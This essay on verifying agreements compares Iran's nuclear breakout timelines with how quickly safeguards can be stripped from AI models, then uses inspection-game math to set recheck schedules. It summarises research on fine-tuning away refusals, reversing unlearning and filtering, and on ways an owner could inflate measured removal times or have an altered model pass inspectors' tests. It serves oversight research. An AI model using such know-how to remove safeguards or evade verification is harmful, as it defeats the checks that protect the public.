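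Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, made a similar argument about the older machines, calling it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave some 14,000 IR-1s in storage. In Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, Nephew agrees that Iran would use them but argues that it could not do so quickly, because technicians have to install and balance each machine, and rushed work breaks them. During its fastest expansion, Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in one year and about 6,000 in the next. Inspectors would notice a faster pace and raise the alarm, so the response would start earlier.

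FPRI was less confident that disconnecting machines would delay Iran for long. North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and analysts had been unable to find a way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. Nephew opposed destroying the surplus centrifuges because Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace machines that wore out, and a legal factory would have made it harder to spot parts going to a secret plant. His argument is fairly strong for the IR-1s, but he does not address the IR-2m machines, which needed much less space and labour for the same output.

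The performance of individual machines was also uncertain. Heinonen gives a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU a year for the IR-1. 5,060 machines would need about 16 months to do 5,000 SWU at the lower figure and about 12 months at the higher one. Nephew thought 1 SWU was a reasonable assumption, since Iran had wanted to build up a large stock and had little reason to run its machines below capacity.

The limit on the stock had a different weakness, because Iran had to keep shipping out or diluting uranium to stay within it. FPRI pointed out that Iran could stop and blame a breakdown or a transport delay, and its breakout time would shrink while other governments argued about whether it was cheating. Heinonen calls this "creep-out", and saw signs of it under the 2013 interim deal, when none of the IAEA's reports showed the stock of enriched gas below its limit. Nephew says Iran exceeded the limit at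 various times but got back under it by each deadline. The episode suggests that negotiators should specify when a limit applies as carefully as they specify its size.

### One bomb, declared plants

Supporters and opponents of the deal both criticised the idea of breaking out for a single bomb. FPRI argued that Iran would need to test a weapon before anyone believed it had one, that the test would use up the material, and that two bombs' worth would be enough only if the first test worked. Davenport and Masterson agree that one untested bomb is a poor deterrent and would invite an attack. They add that estimates of how long it would take to build the weapon itself ranged from about a year, from former American officials, to about two years, from a leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020.

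FPRI thought the Obama administration was exaggerating the urgency to justify a weak agreement, while Davenport and Masterson worried that a short breakout time could become an excuse for a military strike. There is still a good reason to measure only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb. Enrichment takes large plants that inspectors can watch, but a state can more easily hide the later work, so other governments might not get another clear warning.

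Breakout time also doesn't account for secret plants, because it is calculated from declared centrifuges. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would be more likely to use a secret plant than a declared one. Iran had built Natanz and Fordow in secret, and the Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, counted North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Libya among the countries that had tried this route. The JCPOA dealt with secret plants through separate measures, including 20 years of monitoring at centrifuge factories and 25 years at uranium mines and mills. If these worked, Iran would have had to duplicate its whole supply chain in secret to run a hidden plant.

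Some critics doubted that more time would lead to a better response. *The Iran Time Bomb*, an article by Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh reposted by Derasat, argues that a year might be too short to detect and reverse violations, since officials would first have to validate the evidence. The U.S. Senate record *Senate Hearing 113-677* includes the objection that the only option left after a breakout was detected would probably be military. FPRI thought a strike would take no more than a few weeks, and did not expect Iran to negotiate while racing to build a bomb. It suggested that the prospect of a prompt attack might deter Iran more than a long period of bargaining would.

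Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* also argues that the benchmark makes no sense without a threat of force behind it. Einhorn had made much the same argument, so the dispute was over whether sanctions and diplomacy could work in the months before force became necessary, since most of the year had little value if they could not.

In *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, Rademaker raised a simpler objection to the deal's expiry dates when he asked why a year's warning would stop being important after 10 or 15 years. The deal's supporters could correctly reply that a decade of limits was better than none, but that would not explain why the warning would stop being important.

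### The estimates after 2018

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. In January 2019, American intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at about a year. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits that May. Davenport and Masterson put the estimates at three to six months by June 2020. By then Iran had more than 6,100 IR-1s enriching uranium, several hundred advanced machines and over 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium.

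Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and offered to reverse them in exchange for sanctions relief. Davenport and Masterson take this as evidence that breakout time measures capacity and is weak evidence of intent. Breakout time had fallen by half or more, but they saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

Iran then began to enrich to higher levels, which mattered more than adding machines. In Henderson's example for the Washington Institute, a plant with 6,000 SWU a year starts from 19.75% uranium and produces enough for a bomb in about a month. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. By the formula, enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes only two or three SWU per kilogram of product, depending on the tails. The 5,060 IR-1s that the JCPOA allowed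 could in theory have produced enough for one bomb in under a week, once Iran had set them up for it, so a limit on machines alone would no longer have added much to the breakout time.

These years also gave some indication of how long a response can take. In 2025, Britain, France and Germany cited Iran's violations and asked for the return of the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The sanctions came back 30 days later, on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. But by then Iran had been openly breaking the limits for more than six years. Iran was not rushing to build a bomb, and the American withdrawal had weakened the case for punishing it. Still, a quick procedure did not ensure that governments would quickly agree to use it.

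### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of the month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

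At the end of July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for high enriched uranium was one month, so verification was "already overdue". The agency describes this reminder in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to its board dated 27 February. The one-month goal is therefore still in use, even though the 2022 glossary does not list it. A September 2025 agreement on how to resume inspections lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it terminated.

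By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but to none of the bombed ones. The IAEA had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency called verification of the stock "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice".

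The day after that report's date, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. By June, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, states that the agency cannot provide information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make them.

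Without those figures, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with much confidence. *Coming Up Short* instead estimates the breakout time under a new deal in which Iran gives up every installed centrifuge and all its enriched uranium. Iran's newer machines do about six SWU a year each, and in 2025 it was installing about six cascades (linked groups of roughly 170 machines) a month. At that rate, it could start from nothing and have enough material for a bomb in six or seven months. Under the JCPOA's old limits, it would take four or five months, rather than the year those limits gave in 2015. Both estimates assume that Iran still has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them quickly, which is doubtful after two rounds of bombing.

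Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the first inspection was due on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot make inspections conditional on the removal of threats.

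On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the IAEA's board to let inspectors back in (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, inspectors had gone 17 months without checking material they aim to check every month.

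## How long does it take to remove a model's safeguards?

If a model's only safeguard is training to refuse dangerous requests, a prepared party can undo that training with a few dozen examples, probably in less than an hour on one server. Restoring knowledge that a developer removed from a finished model is about as easy. Teaching dangerous material to a model that never learned it takes longer, although researchers disagree about how much longer.

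Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute) points out that after publication, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can never again control who uses the model or withdraw it. Outside researchers can therefore tamper with these models much as a hostile owner could, and record how much effort it takes.

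### Units of effort

Researchers measure the effort in several ways:

- Clock time is what an inspector would most like to know, but it depends on how many chips are working at once.
- GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models.)
- Training steps are the number of times the computer adjusts the weights.
- Examples and tokens measure the amount of training data. A token is a word or part of a word.
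- Cost can cover chips, data and staff.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives most of these figures for a single experiment, so it is useful for converting between them. The researchers fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion weights for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours.

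Computation grows roughly in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of tokens, so fine-tuning a model with 405 billion weights on the same text would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. A university group with eight GPUs and a company with a thousand would report the same number of steps and tokens, but the university group would need ten days and the company about two hours. The two-hour estimate assumes the company could keep all its GPUs busy, which is optimistic because each step has to wait for the one before.

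Data can cost more than computing. The text in this experiment came from an existing collection of 24,453 documents. Its creators spent over $200,000 on the collection and its accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect good data may become the main obstacle for an attacker, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

### What a measurement has to specify

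The time it takes to remove a model's safeguards, like a conversion time, depends on what the party has already prepared and what it has to produce. Measuring it also requires a rule for how much of its general ability the model must keep.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. They made 40 attempts with different settings for each pairing of model and tampering method, and reported the most damaging one. A prepared party that already knew the most damaging settings would need only the final run instead of the whole search, much as the IAEA's prepared state has already rehearsed making the metal parts.

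OpenAI tested what an even better-prepared party could do by taking that role itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before deciding to release it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the testers used the company's own training systems, and the larger model still did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" in either field. The result is a level of capability and does not show how quickly a party could reach it. But when the owner is the suspect, the owner is the right party to test, because experiments on one university server will tend to overstate how long an owner would need.

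Crude tampering can wreck a model, so Hossain and colleagues count an attempt only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than 10%. When they dropped this condition, the most harmful tampered version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model scored 18% on that test, down from 59%. It looked dangerous by the measure of harmful answers, but it had lost most of the ability that would make those answers useful. The 10% limit is a judgement, and they found that relaxing it to 20% made the tampering look more successful.

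Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge can also be misleading. Several studies use the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which cover harmless topics close to dangerous ones. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A tampered model could therefore gain about 20 points just by learning this trick. To reduce this problem, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

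### Models that have only learned to refuse

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards, such as refusal training, and the same model without them. Its main case study measures this gap in five sizes of Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. To remove the safeguards, the researchers fine-tuned each model on just 51 harmful requests paired with answers that complied.

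The researchers measured each model's knowledge and willingness to help before and after removing its safeguards. They tested knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, which are harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse them. They tested willingness with another 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. Multiplying the two scores gives an estimate of dangerous capability. For example, a model that knows 80% of the answers and complies with half of the requests scores 0.4.

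The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Their knowledge barely changed. It rose with size, from about 55% accuracy for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05 whatever their size, but without safeguards the larger models were considerably more dangerous. An inspector who tested only the original versions would have missed this difference. (The 70-billion version was an exception, since it complied far more often than the others before any tampering.)

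The combined score is only a rough guide. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25 by guessing, and a model may know less about weapons than about the harmless topics in the test. Fine-tuning also made most of the modified models worse at answering ordinary trivia questions, with a grader rating their answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower. The loss was smaller in larger models. A second method, which involves no training, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged, so a strict rule about how much ability must survive would not have protected these models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the work, describes the datasets as "intentionally lightweight", and a determined party would presumably use more data.

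FAR.AI's results allow a rough estimate of how long removing the safeguards would take. Training on the 51 examples, even many times over, would probably involve no more than a million tokens. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, processing a million tokens would take about eight minutes on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 405-billion-parameter model would need about six and a half GPU-hours, or 50 minutes on FAR.AI's eight-GPU server.

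Tests by Hossain and colleagues in 2026 gave no sign that larger models are harder to alter. The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. With 64 examples, they brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.93. The same kind of tampering brought the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 to 0.81 and 0.83. All 21 of the smaller models, including five that other researchers had hardened, exceeded 0.74 under the most effective tampering.

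One hardening method lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with it. Another reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps. Against the full attack, every version that Hossain and colleagues hardened in this experiment still scored at least 0.82. They also cite an earlier review in which the developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. Weak tests probably explain much of this discrepancy, so an inspectorate should be wary of a removal time measured by the people who built the safeguard.

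The removal time is zero for harmful tasks that a model already helps with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is UK AISI's American counterpart.) The model helped the testers write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, and carry out offensive cyber operations. It did this "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

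### Knowledge removed after training

A developer can go further than teaching a model to refuse and try to make it forget, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning takes place after the main training, so the developer can apply it to an existing model.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The original model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to what guessing would give, so on ordinary tests these versions appeared to have forgotten the material. Several kept most of their general ability.

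The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Every method that had preserved the model's general ability lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection. With six of the eight methods, a single training step restored more than 25 points. After the most effective tampering of any kind, seven of the eight models scored between 57% and 71%, so at least one had recovered completely.

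The eighth model reached only 36%, but its developers' method had damaged it so badly that it struggled to write fluently. It scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model. A removal time for the damaged model would apply to a model few people would want to use.

These results all come from one base model, and other models might behave differently. Still, the speed of the recovery suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that remains in the weights. Sixteen steps on a model of this size would take a few minutes at most, so unlearning seems to add almost nothing to refusal training for the purpose of scheduling rechecks.

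### Knowledge the model never learned

The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that might convey knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter, which used a list of suspicious terms, removed about 8–9% of the documents. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

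The models that went through the 17-hour fine-tuning runs showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training withstood. Further training on unrelated text also did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid those other methods.

Yet O'Brien and colleagues call this "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms. It is about 0.06% of the tokens in the original training. They also warn that a better attack might succeed sooner. Their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous material when given the relevant passage, so a party could supply the documents itself. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

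Their argument about the cost of data is also weaker when the developer, rather than an outsider, is removing the safeguards, because the developer knows which documents it filtered out of the training data and may well have kept them. Anyone drafting an agreement that treats filtering as a long-lasting safeguard would have to ask what happened to the excluded files.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the strongly filtered model against the unfiltered one in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They began with a preparatory step that took little compute and left the model's answers unchanged but made it quicker to retrain. After 293 training steps, the filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right, and the unfiltered model got 68.9%. On questions they had not seen, the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered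 model 60%. Without the preparatory step, the filtered model had scored 45% on unseen questions.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance was an artefact of the numerical form in which the weights were written, though they limit this finding to these runs and this amount of training. Their conclusion goes somewhat further than their data. The filtered model still trailed on new questions, which are the better test of usable knowledge, although the size of the remaining gap is uncertain with only three runs of each model. Even so, the original 10,000 steps can no longer serve as a removal time for a prepared party, because the earlier attackers had not changed the numerical form of the weights.

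After the opposite adjustment, the unfiltered model needed 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% on its training questions, more than the filtered model had needed without preparation. The developer had removed nothing from the unfiltered model's training data, and the model's answers were the same as before. An owner who wanted less frequent checks could use such an adjustment to inflate the measured removal time, so inspectors would have to test for it.

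The figures are much smaller for much smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion weights, then fine-tuned it on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 0.10 million tokens. In another version, they filtered the data and also trained the model to predict medical text badly, at intervals throughout its original training. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many.

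At the speed of the GPUs in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, one chip would take about six seconds to train a model of this size on 0.10 million tokens, and about two minutes on 2.09 million. A twentyfold improvement in a defence can therefore leave an inspector with practically the same problem. The defence's advantage grew with model size, from threefold in a model a ninth as large to twentyfold in this one, so it might be much greater in a frontier model, but a model with a billion weights is too small to tell.

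Both studies filtered the training data, yet one set of models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens while the other failed after 0.10 million. The studies differed in model size, subject and filter, but the standard of success probably explains much of the gap. Predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model partly means learning the style and vocabulary of medical writing, which a model may recover well before the facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this explanation. Their suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone, even after fine-tuning equal to 0.08% of the original training, far more than it needed to meet the standard for predicting text.

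*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures how much filtering slows the original training. Removing individual medical tokens left the largest models as poor at medical text as unfiltered models trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents left them as poor as unfiltered models trained with about one-thirtieth. These factors do not measure how long it takes to undo the filtering. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a billion-weight model filtered token by token, it needed 0.23 million tokens to recover, only about twice as many as with document filtering.

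Longer training can undo filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences, with data on viruses filtered out. After further training, one of these models performed almost identically to an unfiltered model on tests involving viral proteins. The researchers scored their models every 500 steps, so they could give the point of recovery only as a range. An inspectorate likewise could not measure a removal time more precisely than the interval between its tests.

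### The results by starting condition

Like the IAEA's table, the one below sorts results by starting condition, which here means what the developer had done to the model before tampering began.

| Starting condition | Source | Model size (weights) | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective safeguard for the task | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Helped with offensive cyber tasks as released | None |
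| Refusal training only | Dombrowski and colleagues | 1–405 billion | Complied with up to 95% of dangerous requests | 51 examples |
| Refusal training only | Hossain and colleagues | 32 and 70 billion | Harmfulness of 0.86 and 0.93 out of 1 | 64 examples |
| Knowledge removed afterwards | Che and colleagues | 8 billion | Regained over 30 percentage points, where general ability was intact | Up to 16 steps and 128 examples |
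| Knowledge never learned | Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| Never learned, and suppressed during training | Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Same standard | 2.09 million tokens |
| Knowledge never learned | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Still resistant at the end | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens, 17 hours on two GPUs |
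| Knowledge never learned, model prepared | Rosati and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Matched the unfiltered model on training questions, 6 points behind on new ones | 293 steps |

The table is ordered somewhat like the IAEA's, since material further from use generally takes more work. But the IAEA's rows share one unit and one endpoint, finished metal parts, while the rows here have different endpoints and only one includes a measured clock time. That time is a lower bound for a particular attack, and a better-prepared attack has since cast doubt on the bound. An inspectorate could treat the first four rows as "under a day" with some confidence, but it could not yet assign a number to a large model that never learned the dangerous material.

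### Closed frontier models

The table includes no closed frontier models, which would matter most to an international agreement, because outsiders do not have their weights. The largest model with a measured result has 405 billion weights and dates from 2024, and the largest filtered language model has 6.9 billion. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some frontier developers said they filtered their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

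The tests are also narrow. Most measure whether a model will answer questions in writing or how it scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was closer to current uses because it gave the model a web browser for biology tasks and a programming environment for cybersecurity tasks. Inspectors would need to know how long it takes to remove safeguards from models that work as agents for hours or days. Restoring a skill of that kind may take more than 51 examples, unless safety training only taught the agent to refuse, in which case it still has the skill.

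Closed models also have safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. These can be effective against customers, but the owner runs them and can switch them off, so they add nothing to the time the owner needs to remove the model's safeguards.

The owner may not need to retrain the model either. Refusal training and unlearning both start from an earlier version that lacks those safeguards, and a developer has ordinary reasons to keep that version, such as research or a later attempt at safety training. An owner who has a copy can remove the safeguards in the time it takes to load a different set of files. Only filtering the original training data avoids this, because no earlier version has the knowledge that was filtered out, unless the developer also trained an unfiltered model for comparison, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

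## Could removal time set how often a model is rechecked?

Suppose an owner begins stripping a model's safeguards an hour after the inspectors leave. Nobody looks at the model again until the next check. Someone then has to analyse the results, and other governments have to do something about them. To stop the violation in time, all of this has to fit within the removal time:

interval between checks + time to analyse the results + response time ≤ removal time

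For nuclear material, the right-hand side of the condition is the conversion time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets a similar condition for a pause in AI development, using the time a rival would need to catch up.

The deadline is the moment the safeguards are gone. The harm would come later, since someone still has to use the altered model, but nobody can predict how much later, and the owner could have made copies by then.

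### Four removal times

Allowing 30 days for a response and a week for analysis takes up 37 days, and the response time matters most. Thirty days is fairly optimistic, because that is how long the UN sanctions on Iran took to return under a procedure designed to be quick. A week is probably more than inspectors need to compare files, but it is short for testing whether a changed model has dangerous abilities.

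| Removal or conversion time | Longest interval between checks |
|---|---|
| One year | 328 days |
| Three months | 54 days |
| Ten days | None |
| Six hours | None |

If governments take a month to respond, no checking schedule is fast enough for the last two rows. Even if inspectors watched continuously and understood at once what they saw, governments would act about three weeks too late in the ten-day case. The IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium and uranium metal already breaks the condition, as Cochran complained. Slow analysis can also use up most of the available time. Heinonen allowed at least two months for environmental samples from Iran, and with that delay plus the month-long response, the three-month row would leave a single day between checks.

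Governments could save time by agreeing on a response in advance. If they could act within a week and the analysis took a day, a ten-day removal time would leave two days between checks, which would be demanding but possible. A six-hour removal time would still leave no time between checks, unless the response was automatic.

### Checks at random times

Inspectors could also arrive without warning. Suppose they make r checks a year on average and are equally likely to arrive at any moment, however recently they last came. Let C be the time available, and divide it into n very short slices. The chance of a check in any one slice is rC/n, so the chance of no check at all is (1 − rC/n)ⁿ. This approaches exp(−rC) as the slices get shorter, which gives:

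chance of at least one check within C = 1 − exp(−rC)

The IAEA's 2001 glossary counts a detection probability of 90% as "high" and 20% as "low". These figures describe the chance that an audit of nuclear material reveals a loss, so applying them to the timing of visits goes beyond their original meaning. However, the IAEA's 2022 glossary does combine probability and time in an example of a performance target, which sets a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise rates proposed verification methods partly by their chance of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government.

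For a 90% chance, exp(−rC) has to equal 0.1, so rC is about 2.3. For 20%, rC is about 0.22.

| Time available (C) | Checks a year for a 90% chance | Checks a year for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Three months | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Ten days | 84 | 8 |
| Six hours | 3,400 | 330 |

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year worldwide. An inspectorate that wanted a 90% chance of checking a single model within six hours would have to check it more often than that, an average of nine times a day, including nights and weekends.

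These figures leave no time for analysis or a response. If those take 37 days, the number of checks in the three-month row rises from 9.2 a year to about 16, because a check has to fall within the first 54 days to be useful. The one-year row hardly changes. In the ten-day and six-hour rows, no number of checks is enough, because both times are shorter than 37 days.

The formula also assumes that every check would reveal the change. If each check had only a 50% chance of doing so, inspectors would need twice as many, or about 6,700 a year in the six-hour case. That figure assumes that the failures are independent. An altered model that could recognise the inspectors' test might pass it however often they repeated it. A check would also reveal little if the owner could restore the verified snapshot before the inspectors reached the machine.

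More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. The IAEA usually accepts a chance of 5% or less that its statistical tests will suggest a loss when nothing is missing. At 5%, 84 checks a year would produce about four false alarms, and 3,400 would produce about 170, or nearly one every two days. Comparing files should cause far fewer false alarms than testing behaviour, since two files either match or do not. But inspectors judging whether a legitimately updated model has become more dangerous will sometimes be wrong, and after a few dozen false alarms governments would be slower to respond to a real alarm.

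### What the check is for

So far the purpose of a check has been to stop a violation before it does harm. Inspectors may have more modest aims, such as deterring the owner from trying or limiting how long an altered model can go unnoticed.

Mathematicians have studied these aims through inspection games, models in which an inspector with a limited number of checks faces a party that chooses whether and when to break the rules. The earliest games, from the Cold War, concerned arms control, including a nuclear test ban. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) sort inspection games into two main kinds. In "critical time" games, the inspector wins by detecting a violation within a set period and otherwise loses. This idea comes from the IAEA's conversion times. In "playing for time" games, the violator gains more the longer the violation stays hidden.

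**Deterrence.** Inspections deter a violation, according to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), if the inspected party expects to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them. Avenhaus and Krieger work this out for a critical-time game by dividing the year into periods as long as the critical time. A violator who escapes timely detection gains d, one who is caught in time loses b, and a check misses a violation with probability β. If inspectors check a share q of the periods, chosen unpredictably, the violator's expected gain is:

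d − q(1 − β)(b + d)

This is negative, so that violation does not pay, when:

q > 1 / [(1 − β)(1 + b/d)]

Their example is a night watchman in a museum. His shift lasts 12 hours and a burglary takes 15 minutes, so the shift has 48 periods of that length. If a burglar who is caught loses three times what the theft is worth, and the watchman never misses a burglary in a period he covers, he has to cover a quarter of the periods. That means 12 rounds a night, or one an hour on average.

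With the same ratio of loss to gain, inspectors would need about nine checks a year if the critical time is ten days, and 365 if it is six hours. Both numbers are roughly a ninth of what a 90% chance of detection requires. The number of checks still rises as the critical time gets shorter, but only because, in the game, a violator who is caught late goes unpunished.

That assumption suits a state that has finished a bomb and can threaten to use it, but not most owners of AI models. A company that altered its model in six hours could still lose contracts, its licence or its supply of chips if inspectors found out a month later. The critical time for deterrence is the time until punishment stops working, which in many cases would be much longer than the removal time. It might be short for a government that wanted the altered model for one decisive act.

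In a playing-for-time game, the violator faces the same penalty no matter when inspectors find the violation. Suppose the penalty cancels out four months of gains and inspectors come every three months. An owner who starts just after a visit gains for only three months before the next one, so the violation leaves them worse off if the check is reliable. This result is almost the same whether the removal took six minutes or six hours.

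Nobody knows the gains and losses precisely. Avenhaus and Krieger expect inspectors to have only rough estimates of them, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Deterrence can fail even if the estimates are right. In a worked example, Gan finds that a 32% chance of timely detection is just enough to deter a rival, but a rival that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

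An inspectorate may accept that it cannot prevent an alteration and aim instead to limit how long the altered model exists. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, model an inspector whose loss grows in proportion to the time between a violation and its detection. The governments that sign an agreement would then have to decide how long they would tolerate an altered model. If they accept 60 days, and analysis and response take 37, inspectors have to come every 23 days. Inspectors could add the removal time to this interval, since the altered model does not exist until the removal is complete, but an extra six hours makes little difference.

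The acceptable number of days of exposure depends on what the altered model could do and how many people could use it. Testers can provide evidence on both, but choosing the number is a political decision that cannot be derived from a measured removal time. The interval between checks depends directly on the removal time only if the aim is to stop a violation before it does harm.

### Fixed or random dates?

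In inspection games, the advantage of unannounced checks over a published timetable depends on what the owner can see. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a facility that has a full inspection at the start and end of each year and one extra check in between. If the owner has to choose the date of the violation in advance, the inspector does best to choose the date of the check at random from the first 63% of the year, with later dates in that range more likely. The violation then stays hidden for 4.4 months on average. It could stay hidden for six months if everyone knew the check would come in mid-year.

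If the owner can wait and see when the check happens, random dates lose this advantage. The owner could start on the first day of the year and stay hidden until the check, or start right after the check and stay hidden until the end of the year. The two periods always add up to a year, so at least one of them averages six months or more. The inspector can do no better than a fixed check in the middle of the year. With more checks, the best plan is to space them evenly.

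The owner of an AI model can easily wait until right after a check to alter it, because the alteration takes hours and needs little preparation that inspectors would notice. If there are four evenly spaced checks a year, the owner then has three months before the next one. If the checks come at random times, averaging four a year, the wait is also three months on average, but it has a 10% chance of lasting about seven months or more. Fixed dates are therefore at least as good for limiting how long an alteration goes undetected, provided the owner cannot hide the altered model in time for each check.

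Random checks are more useful than fixed ones when inspectors cannot come often enough to meet a deadline. Suppose they can make 12 checks a year and need to find an alteration within ten days. A fixed monthly schedule gives them no chance against an owner who starts right after a visit, while random checks give them a 28% chance. If the deadline is six hours, random checks give them less than a 1% chance. Fixed dates are better when inspectors can come as often as the deadline requires. If the deadline is one year, one fixed check a year will always fall within it, but random checks would have to average 2.3 a year to give a 90% chance of that.

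Inspectors could raise the 28% to about 33% by checking in 12 different ten-day periods of the year, chosen at random. The improvement holds only if the owner cannot react to the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's classic game, in which the inspected party can count the visits. Once the inspector has used up the quota, a violator is safe for the rest of the year. An owner could exploit an agreement that promised exactly 12 checks a year in the same way. Setting an average rate instead would prevent this, because the owner could not use a visit today to predict whether another was coming tomorrow.

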